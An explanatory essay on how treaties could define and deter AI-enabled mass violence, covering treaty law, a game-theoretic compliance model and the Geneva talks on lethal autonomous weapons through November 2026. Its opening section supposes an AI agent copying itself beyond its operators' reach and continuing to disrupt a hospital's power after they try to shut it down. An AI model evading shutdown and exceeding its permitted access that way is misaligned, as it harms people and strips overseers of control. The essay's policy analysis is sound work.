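# Treaties against AI-enabled mass violence: defining violations and giving states reasons to comply

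## What a treaty prohibition must do, and when obeying it pays

Treaties against AI-enabled mass violence are agreements between states that limit how artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to mass killing. So far, governments mostly have older treaties to work with, on landmines and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with a growing number of talks, drafts and proposals about AI itself.

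AI could contribute to mass violence in three ways. First, it can be part of a weapon. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. For example, a drone might fly to a front line, search for vehicles that match a stored profile and attack one with no further order from its crew. Second, AI can help people make weapons. A small group trying to grow a dangerous pathogen might ask a chatbot why its cultures keep dying and get the answer a trained microbiologist would have given. Third, an AI system can act outside human control. An agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) might copy itself to computers its operators cannot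 reach and keep disrupting a hospital's power supply after they have tried to shut it down.

A treaty against AI-enabled mass violence must define what counts as a violation, meaning an act or omission that it forbids to its parties, the states that have agreed to be bound by it. Governments that could gain by cheating also need a reason to obey. These requirements are connected, because a government has little to fear from being caught if the other parties cannot agree that what it did was forbidden.

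### How a treaty binds a state

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Signing a treaty often does not bind a state to it. If the treaty calls for ratification, the state takes on the obligations only when it ratifies, a later, formal act of consent. Between signing and ratifying, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision on itself, unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

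Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. Parties can leave on whatever terms the text contains. If it contains none, they can leave only if the drafters meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and they must give twelve months' notice. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only in narrow cases. A government that had accepted a limit on AI might invoke this ground if the technology changed, but it would have to show, among other things, that the parties had not foreseen the change.

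No world police force enforces treaties. The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that international tribunals can generally settle disputes about what a treaty means only if the parties consent. The law mostly offers an injured state permission to stop complying too. This permission requires a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-state treaty, the victim may then suspend or end the agreement. In a larger one, the remaining parties can do so if they all agree. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a breach of many arms limits would.

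The most common legal response to a state that violates a treaty is to stop complying with it too. The United Nations convention permits this, except for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect the human person. A state whose enemy sends drones to hunt civilians gains no right under this rule to do the same. States can therefore respond this way to violations of a cap on weapons, but not to violations of the core of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict.

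### Five ways to define a violation

Drafters can attach a prohibition to at least five different things. The wording here is illustrative and comes from no actual treaty.

- Design: "No party shall produce or possess a weapon able to attack persons without an operator's approval of each target."
- Use or effect: "No party shall attack persons with any weapon unless an operator has approved each target."
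- Purpose: "No party shall develop or hold an AI model for designing pathogens, except for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes."
- Measured quantity: "No party shall permit the training of an AI model with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations."
- Procedure: "Each party shall declare its large data centres by 31 March each year, and admit inspectors within 72 hours of a request."

When a treaty regulates how something is built, the object itself is evidence of a violation, and an inspector can find it before anyone gets hurt. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) shows how much this can matter with an example from the political scientist Ronald Mitchell's work on oil pollution at sea. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times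 the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. The tanks cost money and reduced the cargo a ship could carry, yet compliance was almost perfect. Port officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the penalty changed along with the rule, the case can't show how much of the improvement came from the design rule alone. But the equipment rule made the penalty usable, because officials could still find a missing tank in port, long after the ship had left an oil slick behind.

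Design rules work badly when outsiders cannot see the feature that matters. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but a treaty with the Soviet Union banned testing the "components" of such a system. A special legal unit in the Pentagon cleared the tests, reasoning that the items could not perform as components, usually because of power limits or other design features that outsiders could not necessarily observe. The unit's rules were classified. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. The problem is worse with autonomous weapons. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, describes a US Defense Department scheme that sorts weapons into those that need human authorisation for each engagement, those that a human can only override, and those that operate with full autonomy once activated.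 The same airframe could fall into any of the three classes, depending on its software.

A rule about use or effect is harder to evade by redesigning a weapon, because it also applies to new weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that most states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons make a related argument about the word "lethal", that lethality is an effect of how a weapon is used and not an intrinsic characteristic of it. The weakness of such a rule is that the evidence comes after the harm, and the accused government can dispute who fired or insist that an operator approved the target.

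Trade law offers an extreme version of the effect rule. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a party could complain about another's measure "whether or not it conflicts" with the agreement, if the measure impaired benefits the complaining party had expected. That wording is hard to evade, but it leaves a lot to argue about. GATT's ban on import quotas was much more specific, and American trade lawyers got around it by arranging for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales to the United States "voluntarily". Chayes and Chayes ask whether this broke the agreement but do not answer.

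Purpose rules suit dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and military or criminal uses. The bans on chemical and biological weapons use such a rule, called the general purpose criterion, which forbids a material for every purpose except the peaceful ones listed. The rule still applies when somebody invents a new toxin. But the accuser has to prove intention from evidence such as odd quantities or unexplained secrecy, and a state with a real vaccine programme can use it as cover for weapons work.

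A numerical limit leaves little to argue about once compliance has been measured, but the measurement can be hard to get. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let its parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and Downs and colleagues report that two American carriers came closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, nonetheless call the limits on large warships the most successful arms control of the period, arguing that spies could verify them reliably. Both accounts may be right if spies could count the ships in a shipyard but could not determine their tonnage.

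States also shift their effort into whatever a numerical limit leaves out. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both countries add submarine-launched missiles and improve the missiles themselves. The limit itself can also be wrong. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A cap on training operations could likewise fail through false reports, through capability gains that need no extra computation, or because the drafters set the limit too high.

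Breaking a procedural rule is probably the easiest violation to prove. An accuser need only show that a state missed a deadline or kept inspectors out, not that a weapon exists. A state can evade such a rule by appearing to comply, for example by declaring nine of its ten data centres. States can also dispute whether a procedure was breached. The same US-Soviet agreement forbade "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, and the United States then put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, ostensibly to keep out the weather. The next agreement settled the dispute by banning shelters that impeded verification.

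Adding detail to a treaty only partly solves the problem of imprecise wording. Chayes and Chayes compare the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which has five articles on two or three pages, with a later strategic arms treaty the size of a telephone book. Precise wording also creates loopholes, because whatever a long list leaves out looks permitted.

### When restraint pays

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In this model, two states each choose in every round whether to restrain themselves or cheat. Each gets $R$ if both restrain themselves and $P$ if both cheat. A state that cheats alone gets $T$, and its victim gets $S$, with $T > R > P > S$. If there is only one round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and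 get $P$, although both would have preferred $R$.

Repetition can change this. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, and let $q$ be the chance per period that the other side detects cheating. After detection, restraint ends for good, a response that Downs and colleagues call the "grim strategy". A state that always restrains itself gets $R$ now and $R$ in every later period, which is worth $R + \delta R/(1-\delta)$. If it cheats once it gets $T$ now. Then with probability $q$ it faces $P$ for ever, and with probability $1-q$ nobody notices and it goes on receiving $R$. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

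$$R + \frac{\delta R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta\,[\,qP + (1-q)R\,]}{1-\delta}.$$

Collecting terms gives $\delta q (R-P)/(1-\delta) \ge T - R$: the expected future loss must at least match the immediate gain. Solved for the chance of detection, this is

$$q \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\delta)(T-R)}{\delta(R-P)}.$$

A state that plans to cheat in every period until somebody catches it faces exactly the same condition.

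With $R=3$, $P=1$ and $\delta=0.9$, the condition becomes $q \ge (T-3)/18$. If cheating alone is worth $T=5$, a detection chance of about 0.11 per period is enough, so fairly sloppy inspection will do. At $T=20$ the chance must be about 0.94. Above $T=21$ no inspection system suffices, because the required chance exceeds 1 (at $T=25$ it is about 1.22).

Better inspection is only one way to meet the condition. Patience matters a great deal, since with $\delta=0.5$ even the mild temptation of $T=5$ requires certain detection. The severity of punishment matters too. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from the evasion than he loses by its consequences. He distinguished military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, which corresponds to $P$, from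 measures that go further. If the other states can push the cheater's later payoffs down to 0, they can deter cheating even in the otherwise hopeless case of $T=25$, with a detection chance of about 0.81.

Downs and colleagues show the same effect with tariffs. In their example, two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Permanent punishment, the heaviest in their model, can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits.

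The wording of a prohibition affects $q$, because a government is deterred by the chance that others will both see the act and treat it as a violation. If inspectors have a 50% chance of spotting some activity, and the other parties then have a 20% chance of agreeing that the text forbids it, the effective $q$ is 0.10. That is too low to meet the condition even in the easy case of $T=5$.

These numbers are illustrations that rest on strong assumptions. The model has only two states, and they are equal. With fifty parties, it is less clear who bears the burden of retaliating, and with unequal parties, the weaker one's retaliation may not hurt the stronger. The model also assumes no false alarms, as does Coe and Vaynman's more elaborate version. If honest states faced a 5 percent chance of a mistaken accusation in each period, and every accusation ended the deal, only about 36 percent of treaties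 that every party obeyed would survive twenty periods. Real parties would therefore want milder penalties, which deter less.

For mass violence, the most important assumption is that the cheated state can still retaliate. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a secret arms programme has some chance of succeeding in every period, and success permanently strengthens the cheater's bargaining position. Detection after that cannot restore the old balance. If an AI weapon could disable an opponent's forces in one blow, the opponent would have no later period in which to retaliate.

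In an assurance game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself, so $R$ is larger than $T$. The required $q$ is then negative, and restraint can hold without inspection. Both sides may still cheat if each fears that the other will. With $R=3$, $T=2$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the other side is at least 50 percent likely to do so. If being the victim is much worse, say $S=-5$, it needs to be about 86 percent sure. The purpose of inspection here is to reassure honest governments, though it may also expose their military secrets. A government that regards uncontrolled AI agents as a danger to itself is plausibly in an assurance game with its rivals, but one that expects autonomous weapons to win its next war probably is not.

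### What a good compliance record proves

States seem to comply with treaties most of the time, and political scientists disagree about why. Chayes and Chayes assume that states have a general tendency to comply. They do not claim to have proved this, and they think nobody could, because there is no way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give three reasons for the assumption. Reweighing the pros and cons every week takes time and resources, so officials follow the rule they have. Governments negotiate for years over texts that suit their interests, and those interests shift during the talks. Officials also feel that they ought to obey the law.

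On this view, most non-compliance is not deliberate. The treaty language is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes it must make take time. Capacity matters most when a treaty ultimately aims to change private behaviour. Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but one that has promised to cut sulphur emissions has to regulate power stations and cars. Similarly, a government that promises not to field autonomous weapons mainly has to control its own army. To keep private companies' models from helping a bomb-maker or escaping their operators, it needs laws, technical staff and inspectors that many states lack. The main remedies are therefore clearer rules, technical help and openness. Sanctions are a much lower priority because they are costly and hard to organise.

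Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary, as their opponents think. They imagine a school board member who finds few mistakes at school concerts after the district cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. In fact, the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to sign treaties that require little change from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of that change the "depth" of cooperation. Their argument fits the condition on $q$. When $T$ is barely above $R$, almost any chance of detection is enough to deter a violation, so we should expect high compliance with hardly any enforcement.

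Downs and colleagues' best evidence comes from trade, where the rules became stricter over time. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and the members authorised retaliation once in the agreement's history. When governments agreed to deeper commitments under the World Trade Organization, they also made approval for retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Arms control supports the argument less well. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, both without formal enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system, whose behaviour serves as the baseline, was disappearing. That answer is weak for the missile treaty, which dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A better answer may be that each side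 could have rebuilt its missiles if the other cheated, which is a kind of informal enforcement that their model allows.

The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Chayes and Chayes write that if Moscow had built a forbidden missile defence, the American reaction would have been hostile "across the board" and would have endangered cooperation for a long time. They count this as evidence for the force of norms. In the model, the same reaction is a punishment, because it gives the violator a low payoff after detection. They also cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of US foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases of inconvenient commitments where compliance was seriously in doubt. This could mean that states rarely want to break their commitments, or equally that they rarely make commitments that would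 hurt them to keep.

For AI the second reading is more worrying, since a treaty that required states to give up a useful weapon or slow a leading company would be deep by any measure. Downs and colleagues mention one possible way out, which is to admit only states that will not need to defect very often and let them set and enforce a higher standard among themselves. The states left outside would then have no obligations under the treaty. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether governments really have to choose between a demanding treaty and one with many members.

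## Autonomous weapons: the Geneva talks on a prohibition

Governments have tried to regulate autonomous weapons through talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The treaty has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that the other 127 support.

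In 2016 the parties agreed to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its latest mandate, which ran from 2024 to 2026, was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so diplomats would write the contents of a possible agreement before deciding whether it should be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group finished in September 2026 with a report that every party accepted. The report is not a treaty, so no state can violate it yet. It does show what these governments agreed to call forbidden, and the earlier drafts include prohibitions that they did not all accept.

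### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, starts with a working definition, which the diplomats call a characterisation and may change later. It defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand, for instance by programming it to look for tanks. It also counts if its user intends only to destroy equipment or injure people, not to kill. A weapon that meets the characterisation is subject to the rest of the text, but is not illegal for that reason alone.

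The draft then bans the use of any LAWS that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also bans using a LAWS if, in the circumstances, its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the degree that IHL requires, and it bans directing a LAWS at civilians or civilian objects. The first ban applies to a weapon everywhere, while the ban on unforeseeable effects depends on the setting, since a commander may be able to foresee what a munition will do over an empty desert but not over a market.

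The draft is weaker on making weapons than on using them. It says states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, although they may keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. Although "shall refrain from" sounds softer than "it is prohibited", diplomats read "shall" as the language of a binding treaty, and several later objected to it for that reason. Most of the remaining duties use "should", which marks a recommendation that a state can ignore without committing a violation.

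The paragraphs on human judgement and control show how much this choice of verb matters. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", the draft reads, to keep the use and effects of LAWS within the law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and pays due regard to ethical considerations
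- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects
- safeguards that stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission, unless a human intervenes
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
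- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

States should also review the legality of new systems, test them in realistic simulations, train their operators, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The draft returns to stronger wording at the end, where it says states "must" ensure that individuals are accountable, take all appropriate steps to suppress violations, and have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. It leaves these investigations to the states themselves and provides for no inspectors, no international body to hear complaints and no penalties.

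Diplomats call this structure the two-tier model. It prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the others, which avoids outlawing, for example, a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles. The December draft separates the tiers by IHL rather than by any technical feature. It prohibits a weapon if nobody could use it lawfully, either at all or in the place in question. The rules for the regulated tier are largely recommendations, so they are weaker than the word "regulated" suggests.

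### What changed by September 2026

The chair dates the adoption of the final report to Friday 4 September, while the campaign group Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because the chair, with work still to do on Friday evening, asked the delegates to "stop the clock" and come back at 7:30, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. Speech-recognition software produces these transcripts, which are not official records, so their wording may not be exact.

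Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text by demanding changes to provisions that had wide support. It lists several losses, and the earlier drafts support some of these claims better than others.

The charge is right about design and development. The December draft had a paragraph on manufacture and transfer, and another under which states must take the prohibitions into account in the design and development of LAWS as well as in their use. The chair deleted the manufacture paragraph on 3 September. He explained, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, which removed the only prohibition that a state could break before anybody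 was hurt. The wording on legal reviews of new weapons seems to have become stronger. The December draft used "should" for these reviews, and on the last day Turkey counted their paragraph among those that use "must".

The reference to ethical considerations was also in the December draft, in the clause on the chain of command. "Due regard" would have been nearly impossible to enforce. Still, apart from a general paragraph on humanity and the public conscience, this was the only part of the draft that called for a commander to consider anything beyond legality.

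The group added the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" to its draft in the first half of 2026 and removed them in its final days. They do not appear in the December draft, but the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that they were in the July 2026 version. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not see terms in this part of the text as agreed terms of IHL, and he tried to save the paragraph by adding clarifications. According to Human Rights Watch, the words were gone by the end of the session. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, which is consistent with a late removal. The chair summarised the remaining text as requiring that the use and anticipated effects of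 LAWS can be understood, which is close to the December draft.

Human Rights Watch says the report's scope narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL) alone. In December, the text called for human control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". When the chair presented the final report to diplomats preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described human control as a means to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat wider than IHL. Under either description, the text no longer covers police or border guards who use such weapons in peacetime.

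The December draft advised states to restrict LAWS to "military objects". This advice had already disappeared by July, and the ICRC wanted it restored in a stricter form.

The characterisation changed in two ways. The final version defines a system by what it "is capable of", and the chair put on record that neither the purpose of the design nor the primary function matters. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and did not adopt them. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon by calling it defensive. But the new version also excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves. The chair's example was a particular formation that they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, the characterisation still covers the weapon.

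This exclusion resembles American policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such weapons have long existed. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a US Army missile designed to release six submunitions over a group of targets. Each submunition could search for an armoured vehicle and attack it on its own. A characterisation without the exclusion would have covered that missile.

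Before the report's adoption, Turkey stated that it understood each "must" in the text to reflect existing obligations and to apply to a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the detailed rules for protecting civilians, and it declined to treat the report's wording as settled customary law that would bind it anyway. It added that references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data. On this reading, two governments could accept the same sentence and use the same weapon in the same way, yet only one would be in breach. A future treaty could avoid this by stating its rules in full instead of referring to the law each party has already accepted.

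### A loitering munition near a town

Suppose an artillery unit launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It is set to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in the next six hours within five kilometres of a road junction at the edge of a town, without anyone approving the target.

Under the December draft this is clearly a LAWS, since the operator sets the parameters and the munition then operates on its own. It is not incapable of lawful use, because it could be used against tanks in open country without endangering anyone else. For the same reason, the duty not to manufacture or transfer unlawful systems does not apply. The clause on effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit might still cover it.

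Suppose, as a made-up example, that the munition mistakes one in every thousand civilian vehicles for an armoured one, and that 200 civilian vehicles an hour pass through the area. If no real target turns up in six hours, the chance that it selects at least one civilian vehicle is $1-0.999^{1200}$, or about 70 percent. With a limit of half an hour, the chance would be about 10 percent. An accuser could argue that a commander who accepts a 70 percent risk has not limited the effects as IHL requires. The commander could answer that he knew the error rate, that he expected tanks within minutes, and that IHL sets no maximum error rate. Both arguments are reasonable, and the draft does not settle which is right. The unit followed the draft's recommended measures for human control by setting a time limit, a perimeter and a type of target, but the draft never specifies how long is too long.

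The final report keeps the ban on effects that cannot be anticipated and limited, though Turkey included that paragraph among the ones it was interpreting. But a commander can now avoid having a munition characterised as a LAWS by ordering an attack on a specific group. If the order is to attack "armoured vehicles near the junction", the munition is a LAWS because it determines which objects belong to that class. If the order is to attack the tank company that a scout saw at the junction an hour ago, the target is a specific group and the special rules do not apply. IHL would still apply, including the duty to take precautions for the people in the town. But the weapon, the software and the burnt-out tractor might be identical in both cases, with only the order differing.

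That order is in the files of the army that gave it. The other side can collect wreckage, which may identify the model of munition, but will find it much harder to establish whether an operator approved the strike over a video link, how long the munition had been in the air, or what it had classified the tractor as. The July draft's traceability requirement might have obliged armies to keep records of such facts, though not necessarily to show them to anyone. Under both the December and the final versions, then, an army that commits a violation is also the party best able to prove it.

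The model in the previous section illustrates how weak this makes deterrence. Suppose outsiders notice 90 percent of suspicious strikes, can show in 20 percent of those cases that no human approved the target, and persuade other governments half the time that the text forbids what happened. The effective chance of detection is then $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.09$, which is below the 0.11 needed to deter even the mild temptation in that section's example. The victim of a breach would also have little room to retaliate in kind, because a protocol on autonomous weapons would probably count, at least in part, as a humanitarian treaty.

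Some of the measures need no outside enforcement, because states are likely to follow them whatever other states do. An army does not want a munition that changes its own mission or that its crew cannot switch off, because such a weapon might attack the army's own soldiers. But a government might want to cheat on the limits to duration, area and type of target, because they give its army fewer opportunities to hit the enemy.

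### Whether the ban adds to existing law

A common objection to banning weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" is that the ban would achieve nothing, because governments are already forbidden to use them. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed in a 2025 resolution that any weapon, including an autonomous one, "that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used".

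Supporters of the text reply that its value is in the detail. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reports that at the March 2026 session the ICRC argued that the text should go beyond restating IHL by clarifying how its rules apply to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures. Pakistan told delegations to ask whether the safeguards can deal with the problems of this century, instead of whether a phrase already appears in IHL. For example, IHL requires "feasible precautions", and lawyers can argue for years about whether these include a limit on how long a munition may circle. A rule that no munition may search for targets for longer than thirty minutes near a populated area would settle the question, and it would forbid some attacks that are lawful today.

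Such limits could do what the reply claims, but the December draft doesn't contain that rule. It lists duration, area and number of attacks as things a state should limit, but it gives no figures and imposes no obligation. The objection is therefore largely correct about the prohibitions. The main exception was a paragraph that would have extended the ban from use in battle to manufacture and transfer, but the chair deleted it.

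The ICRC's own proposals do add content. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest. It considered the July draft good enough on unpredictable weapons. In that draft, the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated would have worked together with the requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. That requirement has since been removed, so the ban would have to work without it.

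The draft never included the prohibition on targeting people. The ICRC's wording would cover LAWS designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile represents persons in some other way. Enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets, so this goes well beyond existing law. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police and other security forces might use such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals might get hold of them.

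Its remaining proposal would allow LAWS to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. IHL also allows attacks on civilian objects while the enemy is using them for military purposes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. A machine that had learned to treat the bus as a target might strike it after it had returned to civilian use, whereas a tank never becomes a civilian object in this way.

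The munition near the junction would pass both tests. It looks for armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, and its target profile represents the vehicle, not the crew inside. The ICRC would object to it only if its effects were unpredictable. If the unit loaded a profile of infantry instead, the use would be a violation however accurate the sensors were, and nobody would need to argue about error rates or proportionality. This makes the ICRC's ban much clearer than the one in the December draft. It is not much easier to verify, since a target profile is software and an army accused of using the wrong one can still claim that an operator approved the strike. It would also restrict armies more, because troops whose enemies move on foot or in ordinary pick-up trucks would have to keep a human in the decision for almost every attack.

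### What the governments want

The United States holds that IHL already provides the framework. In March 2026 it refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Under a human control standard, an accuser could check whether an operator was able to stop a weapon, whereas the good faith standard would require showing the operator's state of mind.

Varella connects the refusal to a dispute at home a few weeks earlier. The US Department of War had pressed the AI company Anthropic to change terms of use that ruled out fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When the company would not, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then reached an agreement with the department. Under the reported wording, its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".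 If that wording is accurate, US acceptance of an international rule requiring human control would directly widen what the contract forbids. The choice of words in Geneva would then have practical consequences for the American military, though this doesn't prove that the contract influenced the delegation there.

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is an important element in complying with IHL and that each state should decide on its form and method, which leaves the term with no agreed content. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and it expects autonomous weapons to bring big advantages, including less of the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. It also calls the CCW the best possible platform and any other forum counterproductive. Russia opposes new rules and has a veto in the CCW, so it has an obvious interest in keeping the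 subject there.

China is harder to classify. It welcomed the report, supports the "continuous development of rules" on new technologies within the CCW, and wants any next step to be decided by consensus. This position commits it to very little. As long as other military powers block binding rules, China can speak in favour of rules without facing the constraints they would impose.

Israel told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that existing law is sufficient for any future use of these weapons, and it was among the opponents of binding rules in November 2026. Ukraine, unlike the others, is defending itself against an invasion in which drones are central. A drone that can finish an attack by itself keeps working when jamming cuts its radio link, so a strict rule on human control could prevent attacks that Ukraine needs now.

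Supporters of a treaty include Austria, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria argues that without agreed rules each country will develop its own interpretation of the law, until the law means little. Armenia worries that autonomous weapons sold to one buyer will end up with another, and it would have liked the report to address transfers. Joining a treaty is probably an easy choice for most of these states, because they are more likely to face such weapons than to lead in building them and so would give up little.

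Many American allies stand somewhere in between. The United Kingdom wants to preserve the consensus within the CCW. South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada and France were ready to support the September text. France reminded the others that the text was not a treaty.

Counts of supporters vary because they measure different kinds of support. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour some kind of binding instrument. Far fewer had asked to start negotiating from the GGE's text. Their number rose from just over 40 at the beginning of the March session to more than 70 at its end and 76 by September. Of those 76, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with the support of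 163 states. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots had counted 156 votes in favour. General Assembly resolutions of this sort are not binding, so states can vote for them without taking on a legal obligation.

### The November 2026 conference

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year. The seven states named above proposed formal negotiations, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, which was enough to defeat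 it under the consensus rule.

The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties compromised on another verb. Yeni Şafak reports that word as "develop", while the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the parties now had a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The GGE will meet again in 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, it will work on an instrument about applying and implementing IHL in relation to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. That form could be a binding protocol or a non-binding document, which would create no legal obligations for states to violate.

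Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument remains possible. Anews reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that directly target humans. Both views have some merit. The old mandate produced "elements of an instrument", and the new one is at least for the instrument itself. But the same governments will apply the same consensus rule, which a few of them can use against clauses they dislike, as they did in the week before the GGE's report was adopted.

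Another reason for doubt is that Thoni said the talks would clarify which weapons can be prohibited under IHL and which are not prohibited but can be regulated. This keeps the two-tier model but suggests that the prohibited tier would contain only what IHL already rules out. If so, the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has no obvious place in that tier, and any real change in what armies may do would have to come from the regulated tier.

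Negotiating by consensus tends to produce what Downs and colleagues would call shallow agreements, because the government with the most to lose from a rule can remove it before anyone signs.

The supporters have another procedure available. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. The supporters could also take the subject to the General Assembly, or write a treaty outside both bodies, as other governments did with landmines. So far they have preferred to keep the military powers in the talks, even though those powers can veto the text there.

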